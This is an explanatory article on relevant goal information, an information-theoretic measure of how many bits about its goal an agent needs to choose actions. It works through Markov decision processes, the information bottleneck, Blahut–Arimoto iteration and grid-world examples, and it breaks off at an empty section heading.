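# Relevant goal information: how much an agent must know about its goal in order to act

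## Background: choosing actions when the goal can vary

Relevant goal information measures, in bits, how much an agent must know about its current goal to choose its next action well. Sander van Dijk, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in *What do You Want to do Today?* (2010) for agents that pursue different goals at different times, such as animals, robots or simulated figures on a grid.

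A model of behaviour needs to include a goal as well as a state of the world. Van Dijk (2013) illustrates this in his doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, with a kitchen in which a thirsty person should make tea and a hungry person should make a sandwich, although the room is the same for both. The first step, however, requires very little information about the goal. A person who wants tea fills the kettle whether the tea will be green or black, and does not need to know whether they want milk until they get to the fridge.

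To put a number on "very little", one needs a model of decisions over time and a way of measuring information.

### Decisions over time

The model is the Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. At each time step, the world is in some state w, such as the agent's location, and the agent chooses an action a from a fixed set. The transition probability P(w′|w,a) is the chance that the next state is w′. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state. A cost is a negative reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

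A policy, π(a|w), gives the probability of each action in each state. To judge a policy one has to look past the next reward, because a dull step now may lead to a large reward later. The utility of taking action a in state w, and following the policy from then on, is

U(w,a) = Σ P(w′|w,a) [ R(w,a,w′) + γ Σ π(a′|w′) U(w′,a′) ]

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over next actions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. One can also read it as the probability that the agent survives to the next step. Expected utility is the average of U over the states in which the agent may find itself and the actions it takes there.

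In their simulation, van Dijk and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 for every other move, with γ = 0.9. An agent that takes a shortest path from three moves away has a utility of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If it bumps into a wall once, the reward comes a step later and the utility drops to 0.73. The thesis instead gives the agent a reward of −1 for every move except the one that enters the goal. Both schemes favour short paths, but their utilities are not comparable with each other.

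A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Often many policies are optimal. For example, if going north first and going east first are equally quick, so is any random mixture of the two, and the ordinary theory gives no reason to prefer one. But these policies can differ in how much an agent must know to carry them out, and van Dijk uses this difference to choose among them.

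### One world, many goals

So far there is one reward function, and so one task. To let the goal vary, van Dijk uses a family of decision processes that share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each has its own reward function. The goal, g, is the index that selects one of these functions. Changing the goal changes which outcomes bring a reward but leaves walls and doorways where they are.

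Because the goal can vary, the policy takes it as an input and becomes π(a|w,g). The model must also include a goal prior, p(g), which gives the probability that each goal in the set is the current one. A policy's performance is its expected utility averaged over all the goals, weighted by p(g).

Most of the worked examples in this literature are navigation problems. An agent moves north, east, south or west through rooms joined by doorways, and every free cell is equally likely to be the goal. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), reinforcement-learning models commonly take highly rewarding states as the end goals. The definition used here also covers goals that aren't places or states, because the index only has to select a reward function. An animal may want to get away from something, or to have more food than it had before, wherever the food is. Each of these goals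 corresponds to a reward function, though neither picks out a single target state.

The mathematics is the same wherever the goal comes from. Van Dijk and colleagues give the examples of a master commanding a dog and a hungry predator settling on a particular prey. Their model assumes that the agent has one goal at a time and keeps that goal until achieving or abandoning it.

### Measuring information in bits

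Claude Shannon's information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to find out. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The drop from one to the other is the mutual information:

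I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so an agent with four possible moves can use at most 2 bits of information about its goal to choose one, however many goals there are.

Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction when some third variable is already known. For goal G, action A and state W,

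I(G;A|W) = H(A|W) − H(A|G,W)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the action when they see the state but do not know the goal. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the goal. A capital W means an average over states, while I(G;A|w), with a small w, refers to one particular state.

An agent is in a hall with two doors and has one of four equally likely goals, two behind each door. Each goal has probability ¼ and log₂ ¼ is −2, so H(G) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. Identifying the goal would take two yes-or-no questions, but choosing the door takes only one. To an onlooker who does not know the goal, left and right are equally likely, so H(A|w) = 1 bit. To someone who knows it, the door is certain, so H(A|G,w) = 0. The difference is 1 bit. By symmetry, seeing which door the agent takes reduces the onlooker's uncertainty about the goal by the same amount, from 2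 bits to 1, because two of the four goals remain. The other bit, which distinguishes the two goals behind the same door, does not affect what the agent does in the hall.

These numbers depend on the prior. Suppose the two goals on the left have probability 0.45 each and the two on the right 0.05 each. The doors and the agent's behaviour are unchanged, but the entropy of the goal is now about 1.47 bits, and the choice of door uses only about 0.47 bits because the goal is on the left with probability 0.9. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which deals with interaction between a person and a robot, states that every quantity of information about the goal is relative to the prior, and that the prior belongs to whoever would infer the goal from the behaviour. Van Dijk uses a uniform prior throughout as a modelling choice,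 though a real animal's goals are unlikely to be equally frequent.

*Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* by Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006) includes an earlier, similar two-door case. A quiz-show contestant faces two doors, with a prize behind one of them, and the choice again takes 1 bit. This bit is about the state of the world, since the contestant's goal is the same every time. Polani and colleagues also distinguish the amount of information from its value, which is the gain in utility from having it, in whatever units the problem uses. One bit can therefore be worth much more than another.

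### Why the state has to come in

Measuring I(G;A) without conditioning on the state W can completely miss how the agent's action depends on its goal. Suppose a building has two floors, and the agent and its goal are each equally likely to be on either floor, independently of one another. The agent takes the stairs if the floors differ and walks along the corridor if they match. Knowing only the goal's floor doesn't help predict whether the agent will take the stairs, so I(G;A) = 0. If the agent's own floor is also known, the goal's floor determines the action, so I(G;A|W) = 1 bit.

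In logic this pattern is called "exclusive or", and information theorists use the word synergy for cases where knowing one variable makes another more informative. Conditioning on a third variable can also lower the mutual information, when that variable already provides some of the same information as the first. Van Dijk finds that in goal-directed behaviour, conditioning on the state generally raises it. For example, an agent that doesn't know its own location can make little use of knowing that the goal is in the north-east corner.

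### From goal to action

Van Dijk and colleagues represent the model as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The states and actions form a chain through time, in which the current state influences the current action and both influence the next state. The goal is a single node with an arrow to every action, and it stays the same while the state changes.

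No arrow points to the goal, so nothing that happens along the way changes it. No arrow runs from the goal to the states, so the goal can affect the world only through the actions. The states still come to carry information about the goal as the agent moves. For example, knowing that the agent has gone through the left-hand door is enough to rule out two of the four goals.

The diagram also simplifies by assuming that the agent observes the full state of the world, whereas real animals and robots see only part of their surroundings. A single variable therefore represents both the agent's sensors and the state.

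The thesis adds a sketch of how an agent stores its goal, which the network does not specify. The sketch has two stores. A persistent store holds everything about the current goal for as long as the agent pursues it. A working memory with limited capacity holds the part needed for the present action, and the agent combines this part with what it perceives. As the agent moves on, it loads other parts and drops those it no longer needs. Van Dijk and colleagues borrow an example from research on insects, in which a bee that sets out to forage has to consider only which patch to fly to. The individual food sources within the patch become relevant when it arrives.

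An agent can need much less information about its goal to choose each action than to identify the goal fully. In one of van Dijk's grid worlds, the goal has an entropy of 9.4 bits, equivalent to about 680 equally likely cells, but an optimal policy needed an average of 1.06 bits about the goal per action.

The 2010 paper expressly does not assume that an agent that appears to pursue a goal represents it explicitly. In his thesis, van Dijk goes further and argues that any organism able to switch between coherent patterns of behaviour, beyond simply reacting to stimuli, must keep some internal record related to a goal. He applies this to organisms at least as simple as the nematode worm *C. elegans*, but does not claim that his methods map directly onto particular biological processes. Whether or not an agent keeps such a record, one can compute I(G;A|W) from the probabilities of goals, states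 and actions alone.

### The parsimony hypothesis

All this work starts from the parsimony hypothesis, which holds that organisms are under pressure to process no more information than their performance requires. Van Dijk and colleagues argue from evolution that individuals that keep their information processing to the necessary minimum, and use the energy elsewhere, will outperform those that waste it. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, states the principle that organisms minimise the information required to achieve a sufficient utility. The thesis adds a second hypothesis, that evolution also favours putting any spare cognitive capacity to better use. Whether the parsimony hypothesis is true of living things is an empirical question, but the minimum number of bits a task requires is a property of the task and doesn't depend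 on the answer.

The measures began with a 2006 method by Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues for a single task, where the only relevant information is about the state. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv added the goal in a paper they presented at the Artificial Life XII conference in 2010. That paper also contains a first version of new goal information, which is the part of the goal information in an action that earlier behaviour did not already contain. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) formulated the idea for a family of decision processes and used the points where new goal information comes in to build policies with several levels. The 2013 thesis brought this work together. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) still uses the underlying quantity, in the form of the information that action and goal share given the state and one further variable. It proves that this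 information is above zero if the probability of some set of actions varies with the goal once the state and that variable are known.

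## Relevant information for a single task, and how it is computed

Relevant state information is the minimum information about the state, in bits, that an agent must use to reach a given expected utility. Relevant goal information extends this single-task measure. Polani and colleagues derived relevant state information from the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 1999 for extracting the part of one variable that helps predict another. The user of that method has to supply the second variable, such as the label on a training picture. Polani and colleagues used the agent's action as the second variable, because information about the world is relevant to an agent only if it can guide what the agent does.

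The mutual information I(W;A) measures how much information about the state W goes into the action A. The 2006 paper writes S for the state. If one action is best in every state, the agent can act without observing the state and needs 0 bits. If every state needs a different action, the agent must tell all the states apart and needs the full entropy H(W).

### Why the measure is a minimum

Most tasks lie between these extremes, and for them I(W;A) depends on which good policy the agent follows. An earlier version of the measure, from 2001, assumed that the agent picks with equal probability among the optimal actions in each state. Polani and colleagues give an example where this assumption overstates the information needed. It has two equally likely states and two actions. In state 1 only action 1 is optimal, while in state 2 both are. An agent that follows the 2001 rule always takes action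 1 in state 1 and picks either action with equal probability in state 2. Its action therefore depends on the state, and I(W;A) is about 0.31 bit. But the agent could act optimally with 0 bits by taking action 1 in both states.

People waste information in this way too. Someone with two equally quick routes to work might take one when it rains and the other when it's dry. Anyone who sees the route learns something about the weather, although the weather doesn't affect the journey time. The information in an agent's observed behaviour is therefore only an upper limit on what its level of performance requires. The requirement itself is the lowest I(W;A) among all policies that perform at least as well.

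A second fault of the 2001 version was that it counted only strictly optimal actions. Suppose the quiz-show contestant's two doors hide prizes of 100,000 and 99,999 units of money. Always choosing the better door still takes 1 bit of information. Few contestants would make any effort to gain the one extra unit, so a useful measure should be close to 0 here.

### Trading utility against bits

Both faults disappear if one sets a target for expected utility and looks for the policy that meets it with the least information. A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, turns this into a problem without a separate target:

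minimise I(W;A) − β E[U(W,A)] over all policies π(a|w)

With trade-off parameter β, a policy change that uses one more unit of information is worthwhile if it raises expected utility by more than 1/β. As β grows without limit, the solution approaches the optimal policy that uses the least information. As β approaches 0, it approaches the best policy for an agent that can't see the state. Van Dijk and colleagues later defined relevant goal information by applying the same trade-off to information about the goal, given the state.

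Solving the problem for every β traces a curve of the highest utility achievable with each amount of information. A policy below the curve uses more information than its utility requires, or could achieve higher utility with the same information.

β has no meaning apart from the units of utility. If all the payoffs in a task are multiplied by ten, β has to be a tenth as large to give the same policy. A value of 100 in one task and 2 in another therefore doesn't show that the first agent cares more about performance.

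Mathematically, this is almost the same as Shannon's rate-distortion problem, in which a sender must compress a message as far as possible while keeping the errors, or distortion, below some limit. Here the state is the message, the action is the decoded message, and negative utility is the distortion.

Van Dijk illustrates the older problem with a channel that has to copy the numbers 0, 1 and 2, all equally likely, where the size of an error is the distance from the right number. Perfect copying takes 1.58 bits. A channel that transmits no information does best by always producing 1, with an average error of two thirds. Now suppose that any output counts as correct when the input is 2. Zero error then takes only 0.67 bits if each 2 is turned into a 0 or a 1 at random, compared with 0.92 bits if every 2 is turned into a 0. Randomness can therefore reduce the information needed, which is why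 the solutions for agents are often random policies.

### The form of the solution

For a single decision, U(w,a) is just a fixed table of payoffs. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

Σ p(w) π(a|w) ln[π(a|w)/p(a)] − β Σ p(w) π(a|w) U(w,a)

where both sums run over all states and actions, and p(a) = Σ p(w) π(a|w) is the probability of the action averaged over states. The natural logarithm, ln, measures information in nats instead of bits, which keeps the algebra simple. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

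To find the minimum, raise one probability π(a|w) slightly. The first sum then changes at the rate p(w) ln[π(a|w)/p(a)]. (Differentiating the logarithm produces two further terms, but they cancel because p(a) changes along with the policy.) The second part changes at the rate β p(w) U(w,a). Since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. At the minimum no such shift can help, so the difference between the two rates must be the same for every action the agent uses in that state. Dividing by p(w) and writing the constant as −ln Z(w) gives

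ln[π(a|w)/p(a)] − β U(w,a) = −ln Z(w)

and therefore

π(a|w) = p(a) exp(β U(w,a)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of p(a) exp(β U(w,a)) over all actions, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The agent thus begins with its average habits, p(a), and shifts them towards the actions with high payoffs in the present state. When β is small, the shift is slight and the agent behaves much the same in every state. Only differences in payoff within a state matter, because a constant added to all of them multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor, which cancels out. In the quiz show, then, with β = 0.0001 per unit of money, a difference of 100,000 gives an exponent of 10 and the contestant uses almost the whole bit. A difference of 1 gives an exponent of 0.0001, and the contestant uses almost no information.

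Reinforcement learning has long used a similar rule, softmax, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β U(w,a)), without the factor p(a). Work by Still on how agents should explore also balances reward against the number of bits a policy requires, and leads to a similar exponential rule.

### An example with two states

In an example with two equally likely states and two actions, the payoff is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each action is equally frequent on average, so p(a) is ½, and the formula gives the matching action a probability of exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1). That probability is also the expected payoff. The information used is 1 bit minus the entropy of the action given the state.

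| β | Expected payoff | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that uses no information guesses and gets an average reward of 0.5. At β = 2 it uses about 0.47 bit and gets about 0.88, achieving about three quarters of the possible gain over guessing. Using the remaining 0.53 bit adds only another 0.12. With 0.47 bit, the action depends loosely on the state, so the agent gets it wrong about 12 times in 100.

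The factor p(a) matters when the states are not equally likely. Suppose state 1 occurs nine times in ten. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 0.9 with 0 bits, and this is the solution at β = 2. The state starts to affect the agent's choice only when β exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. A softmax agent without this factor would match the state 88% of the time in both states at β = 2. It would use about 0.19 bit and earn only 0.88, less than the agent that always takes action 1.

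### The algorithm

The formula doesn't give the policy outright, because p(a) on the right-hand side depends on the policy on the left. When the agent makes a series of decisions, so does U. The way round this is to guess a policy and correct it repeatedly. Van Dijk's version starts with all actions equally likely and all utilities at 0, and then repeats these steps:

1. Average the current policy over the states to obtain p(a).
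2. Compute a new policy from the formula, using that p(a) and the current utilities.
3. Update the utility of each action in each state from its immediate reward and the discounted utilities of what follows.

The algorithm stops when neither the policy nor the utilities change by more than a small tolerance. The last step is a form of value iteration, the standard method for computing utilities in a Markov decision process.

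For a single decision the payoffs are fixed, so only the first two steps remain. Together they form the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which its two inventors found independently while working on communication channels. In the example with equally likely states and β = 2, suppose the first guess is that the agent takes action 1 on average 80% of the time. The next three rounds lower this to 66%, 57% and 53%, and it eventually converges to 50%. The first guess must give every action some probability, because the formula multiplies by p(a), so an action that starts with zero probability keeps it.

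In this one-decision case, the algorithm provably converges. The quantity to minimise is convex in the policy, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum, and the guarantees for Blahut–Arimoto carry over to the agent's problem.

There is no such proof for a sequence of decisions, because the utility of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so changing the policy also changes the utilities. Polani and colleagues reported that the procedure appeared to settle on a single solution in all their examples, but they had no analytical proof. Seven years later van Dijk still had none, though he found that the procedure converged well in practice. If the agent has to act optimally, the utilities don't depend on how much information it uses. One can therefore compute them first by ordinary value iteration, which is proven to converge, and then minimise the information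 with the utilities held fixed.

The derivation above held U constant while varying the policy. If the procedure settles, the resulting policy is therefore the best trade-off for the utilities it produces, but a quite different policy, with different utilities, could still have a better trade-off overall.

The policy also affects how often each state occurs. An agent may cross a doorway far more often than it visits a remote corner, for example. Both p(a) and I(W;A) are averages over states, so they should change with the policy. Van Dijk instead keeps p(w) fixed, with every state equally likely, as the original method did. A bit that the agent needs in a rarely visited corner then counts as much as a bit it needs in the doorway. The method also leaves out the information that later decisions will need as a result of the present choice, which van Dijk and Polani (2011) added to the calculation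 in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*.

### What the trade-off looks like in longer tasks

Polani and colleagues tried the method on a model of early multicellular life. A colony of identical cells has to reach 100 cells in order to reproduce. At each step it puts some of its cells into growth. With probability 0.4 these double in number, and otherwise they all die. The number of cells it holds back falls by a fixed proportion. For example, if the proportion is a half and a colony of 60 puts 50 cells into growth, it will have 105 cells and reproduce if the growth succeeds, and 5 cells if it fails. The state is the size of the colony, and the utility is the probability of eventually reproducing.

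When all sizes below 100 are equally likely, specifying the size exactly takes about 6.6 bits. The optimal policy needs 4.84 bits and gives an average chance of success of 0.28. At β = 100 the colony needs only 1.73 bits, over 60% less, and its chance of success falls by just 0.01. With almost no information about its size, it still succeeds with probability 0.20. So in this model, most of the information that an optimal colony uses adds little to its chance of success. The optimal policy needs 3.70 bits if the cells held back don't shrink at all, and 5.36 bits if they shrink by a tenth, because the colony then has to distinguish more sizes. The model treats the whole colony as a single decision-maker, so these figures don't give the amount that each cell would need if the cells acted independently.

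In Van Dijk's example, an agent has to reach a goal cell in an open rectangular grid. The optimal policy with the least information needs 0.35 bit per move if the goal is in the north-west corner and 1.19 bits if it is in the middle. The corner goal is also easier for an agent that can't see where it is. That agent earns 0.67 with the corner goal and 0.13 with the middle one, because it can reach the corner by going north or west at random, and the walls keep it from overshooting.

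The policy for the corner goal illustrates the effect of p(a). In most cells, north and west are equally good, but in the cells directly in line with the goal, only one of them is optimal. These cells set the ratio of west to north moves at five to three. The agent chooses between west and north in that ratio in all other cells, so it doesn't need to distinguish those cells from one another.

### Two other measures of relevance

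The 2006 paper contrasts the amount of information with its value, a concept from earlier work in decision theory. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966 as the gain in expected utility from having it. In the example with two equally likely states, knowing the state raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the information is worth 0.5. If the prize were £1,000 instead of 1, the value would be £500, but getting the full payoff would still take 1 bit. Howard's measure gives the most one should pay for a particular fact, whereas Polani and colleagues leave the cost of obtaining information out of their model.

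*Goal relevance as a quantitative model of human task relevance* (Tanner and Itti, 2017) defines a more recent measure, goal relevance, whose name is easily confused with relevant goal information. It represents an agent's beliefs about how it can achieve its goal as a probability distribution. The goal relevance of an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after it, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Seeing a tree across the only bridge to the goal would change these beliefs a great deal, while seeing one in a field off to one side would hardly change them. Tanner and Itti compared their predictions with 38 people's judgements about obstacles in simulated environments. The predictions agreed with the majority response in 83.5% of trials, more often than those of several machine-learning models.

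Goal relevance scores a single observation by its effect on beliefs, while relevant state information is an average over states and depends only on actions. For example, if the agent has to walk the same way for the next ten minutes whether or not the bridge is blocked, the news about the tree has high goal relevance, but the agent doesn't need it for its next step. Goal relevance also seems to capture something about attention. Tanner and Itti (2019), in *A top-down saliency model with goal relevance*, recorded the eye movements of 80 people playing variants of a Mario video game. Adding goal relevance to a model of where the players looked raised its score on a standard measure of gaze prediction from 4.35 to 5.82.

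## How much goal information an action requires

Relevant goal information is the least information about the goal, given the state, that an agent must use to reach a given expected utility. Van Dijk writes this as a minimisation with a constraint:

minimise I(G;A|W) over all policies π(a|w,g), subject to E[U(W,G,A)] ≥ C

Only the policy varies, while the layout of the world, the goal prior and the probability of each state stay fixed. Expected utility must be at least C, but it is averaged over goals, states and actions, so an agent can meet a moderate C by doing well on common goals and badly on rare ones. At the highest C that any policy can reach, the agent has to act optimally for every goal with nonzero probability. If a policy that ignores the goal can meet C, the relevant goal information is 0.

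The solution has nearly the same form as for a single task:

π(a|w,g) = p(a|w) exp(β U(w,g,a)) / Z(w,g)

Here p(a|w) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state w, averaged over its goals. The agent has a separate habit for each state and departs from it when the current goal makes that worthwhile. The algorithm for a single task also finds this policy, with p(a|w) in place of p(a).

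### Choices that make no difference

Suppose an agent stands in an open space and has one of five equally likely goals. Two goals lie due north, one lies due east, and two lie due north-east. Going north first and going east first are equally quick ways to reach the north-east goals, so the agent can choose either first move for each of them.

| Move for the two north-east goals | Goal information in the action (bits) |
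|---|---|
| North for one goal, east for the other | 0.97 |
| North for both | 0.72 |
| North or east with equal probability | 0.57 |
| North with probability 2/3, east with probability 1/3 | 0.55 |

All four policies reach every goal in the fewest possible moves. The policy in the top row treats the two north-east goals differently for no reason, and its action carries almost twice as much goal information as necessary. Taking the minimum over all policies that meet the floor removes such distinctions, as it does for state information.

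Tossing a fair coin between equally good moves uses slightly more information than the minimum. To reach the minimum, the agent should choose north twice as often as east, which is the ratio among the three goals that leave it no choice. Its behaviour for the north-east goals then matches its average behaviour in that spot, so these goals add nothing to the information in the action. The remaining 0.55 bit comes entirely from the other three goals. A later section describes how this matching also affects the routes an agent takes through a building.

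### Goal information given the state

The condition on W matters most when state and goal determine the action only in combination, as in the building with stairs and a corridor. If the state and the goal are each a single bit (0 for the lower floor, 1 for the upper) and action 1 is taking the stairs, the right action is the exclusive-or of the two bits:

| State | Goal | Right action |
|---|---|---|
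| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here I(G;A) is 0 and I(G;A|W) is 1 bit. Minimising I(G;A) would therefore give 0 bits for a task in which an agent that ignores its goal is wrong half the time.

I(G;A) is 0 only because the two states are equally likely. If the state is 0 nine times out of ten, the action usually equals the goal, and I(G;A) rises to 0.53 bit. I(G;A|W) stays at 1 bit because the agent must still look up its goal every time.

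When the goal G and state W are independent, I(G;A) is at most I(G;A|W). The state alone then carries no information about the goal, so I(G;A|W) equals the information that state and action together carry about the goal, which is at least as much as the action carries alone. The argument doesn't apply partway through a journey, when the agent's location already carries information about its goal.

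Adding I(G;A|W) and I(W;A|G) can count the same information twice. In the exclusive-or example, each is 1 bit, but an action with two possible values can't carry 2 bits. Both measures count the same bit, which comes from the combination of state and goal. The correct total is I(W;A) + I(G;A|W), which is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

### Upper and lower bounds

The action limits how much goal information an agent can use:

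I(G;A|W) ≤ H(A|W) ≤ log₂ (number of actions)

An agent choosing among four moves needs at most 2 bits of information about its goal for each move, even in a grid of a million cells, where identifying the goal would take about 20 bits. Van Dijk points out that this gap closes when only a few goals have a high probability, since H(G), the entropy of the goal, may then be small as well.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. That total covers the whole policy, with log m bits for each state. The limit on relevant goal information, also log m bits, applies to a single decision, in which the agent uses only the policy's entry for its current state.

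*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* proves a lower bound based on how much the agent's behaviour varies with its goal. The goal information in an action is at least twice the variance, across goals, of the probability that the action falls in a chosen set. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities p and q is at least 2(p − q)². This gives the bound for the goal information in whether the action falls in the set. The action itself carries at least as much information about the goal, so the bound holds for it too.

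In the example with five goals, suppose the set is "north". Under the best policy, the probability of going north is 1 for two goals, 0 for one and 2/3 for the other two. The variance is 0.133, so the bound is 0.267 nats, or 0.38 bit, compared with the true value of 0.55 bit. Checking how often an agent takes one particular action under each goal therefore gives a lower bound on the goal information in its observed behaviour. This bound applies only to the policy the agent follows, and another policy with the same performance might use less information.

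### Results in the grid worlds

Van Dijk obtained his average of 1.06 bits per action in a grid world of rooms joined by doorways, which he took from work by Şimşek and Barto. He minimised the goal information while requiring the policy to achieve the highest possible utility. Identifying the goal in this world takes 9.4 bits, so an optimal agent needs, on average, about a ninth of that information to choose each move.

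A rough calculation for an open field shows why an action requires close to 1 bit of goal information rather than 2. Suppose the agent is in the middle and its goal is equally likely to be to the north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west. For each goal, two moves are optimal. If the agent always covers the north–south distance first, it only has to know whether the goal is to the north or the south, which is 1 bit. It doesn't need to know whether the goal is to the east or the west until it is level with it. Walls and doorways complicate this, but the agent can still do without most of the details about its goal until later.

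Van Dijk interprets the 1.06 bits as the minimum working memory capacity the agent needs on average. The persistent store still has to hold all 9.4 bits, because a fixed instruction to go north would be useless once the agent had reached the goal's row.

The 2010 experiment by van Dijk and colleagues measured how well an agent performs with less goal information than optimal behaviour needs. It used a world of six rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. Varying β showed that expected utility keeps rising with goal information, but more and more slowly. With about half the information needed for optimal behaviour, the agent still achieved close to 90% of the maximum utility.

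Part of the reason is that many mistakes reduce utility only slightly. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two moves, one to make it and one to undo it. If the goal is 3 moves away, this lowers the utility from 0.81 to 0.66. If the goal is 15 moves away, the utility falls only from 0.23 to 0.19, because discounting has already removed most of the reward. The formula for the policy weights an action by exp(β U). At β = 20, and assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards, the right step gets about 22 times the weight of the wrong one for the near goal, but only 2.4 times for the far one. An agent that limits its use of goal information in this world therefore takes more wrong steps when the goal is far away.

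The 90% therefore depends on the reward scheme. With a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, the wrong step would reduce utility by 2 at any distance. A percentage of the maximum would also be meaningless, since every utility would be zero or negative. Even in the 2010 world, the 90% overstates the benefit of the first half of the information, because it is measured from a utility of zero, and an agent that knows nothing about its goal will sometimes reach it by chance. Measured from that agent's utility, the first half of the information provides less than 90% of the possible gain.

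### Where in the world the agent needs it

The average is 1.06 bits, but individual states can differ greatly. Computing I(G;A|w) separately for each state shows these differences. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* also defines relevant goal information state by state, as the information about its goal that an agent needs to maintain at a given state to select the right action.

For optimal behaviour, each value on the map is the minimum for its own cell. The average I(G;A|W) is a weighted sum of the values for single states, and the habit p(a|w) in one state doesn't constrain the habit in another. With the floor at its maximum, the agent can't make up for a mistake in one cell by doing better elsewhere, so the problem splits into a separate minimisation for each cell. With a lower floor the cells interact, because the agent can use less information in cells where mistakes do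 less harm and more in the others.

In the six-room world of van Dijk and colleagues, the agent needs the most goal information in the central cells, where the goal may be in any direction. In remote cells, most goals lie in the same direction, so it needs less. For example, if nine goals out of ten require a move east and the tenth requires a move north, the agent needs 0.47 bits. Next to a wall, the agent also has fewer useful moves, which lowers the limit on the information it can use.

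The thesis also explains the low values at the edge of the map by where the agent is likely to be going. An agent near the edge is usually on its way to a goal near the edge, so it rarely has to turn back towards the middle. This assumes that location and goal are correlated, as they are during a journey. If the agent is in a random cell with a random goal, only the geometry of the rooms can explain the pattern.

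An agent often needs less goal information in a doorway than in the cells around it. In a doorway it has only two useful actions, going on or going back, so it needs at most 1 bit. It needs even less if most goals are on one side. If the doorway is the only link between one room and five others of the same size, the agent needs about 0.65 bit.

Van Dijk and colleagues found local peaks in relevant goal information in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and most clearly where the lines between different doorways cross. Suppose a room has one door in its north wall and another in its east wall, and the agent starts in the south-west corner. At first, moving north or east brings it closer to both doors, so it doesn't have to choose between them until it is directly south of the north door and directly west of the east door. From there, a step towards either door takes it further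 from the other, so it has to know which door it needs.

The map shows all the goal information that each action uses, including information the agent already used one step earlier. Two cells with equal values can therefore differ in how much of that information is new, which the next section covers. A working memory that holds only 1.06 bits would be large enough on average but too small at the peaks.

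### Exchanging goal information for state information

Sensing the state may cost more than consulting the goal, or less. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore put both kinds of information into one problem:

minimise α I(W;A|G) + (1 − α) I(G;A|W), subject to the same floor on expected utility

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only goal information costs anything, and at 1, only state information does. The solution is

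π(a|w,g) ∝ p(a|g)^α p(a|w)^(1−α) exp(β U(w,g,a))

so the agent now has two habits to draw on. One is what it usually does for this goal, wherever it is, and the other is what it usually does in this place, whatever the goal. The dearer state information is, the more the agent relies on its habit for the goal. (The thesis prints the two powers the other way round, and a minus sign before β, but neither follows from the quantity it minimises.)

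In the 2010 simulation, policies that used more goal information generally also used more state information, since both rise with performance. For the thesis, van Dijk computed the solutions for the whole range of weights and floors in a small six-room world. He found that agents with the same performance could use different mixtures of the two. An agent that knew its location more precisely could consider its goal in less detail, and vice versa. The solutions for α = 0 and α = 1 enclose all the efficient mixtures. A policy outside that region uses more information than its performance requires, however the two kinds are weighted.

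He found this exchange only below optimal performance. At the optimum, changing the relative cost made no difference, as one would expect if the agent strictly needs a certain amount of each kind. This is a result from simulation, without a proof, and a small example shows that it doesn't hold for every task. Take two equally likely states and two equally likely goals, with these best actions:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
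|---|---|---|
| State 1 | left (pays 1) or right (pays 0.9) | left (pays 1) |
| State 2 | right (pays 1) | left (pays 1) |

All other actions have a payoff of 0. The optimal agent goes right only in state 2 with goal 1, and uses half a bit of state information and half a bit of goal information. An agent that accepts an average payoff of 0.975 can ignore the state, going right for goal 1 and left for goal 2. It then uses 1 bit of goal information. Trading state information for goal information slightly lowers performance here, as in van Dijk's rooms.

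If both actions instead give a reward of 1 in state 1 with goal 1, the two policies are equally good, and both are optimal. An optimal agent can therefore replace half a bit of state information with half a bit of goal information without losing any reward. This can happen when the agent is free to choose between equally good actions, and its habit for the place favours one while its habit for the goal favours another. Grid worlds contain many such choices, yet van Dijk saw no exchange at the optimum in his. Another layout could allow one.

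### How far the figures depend on the model

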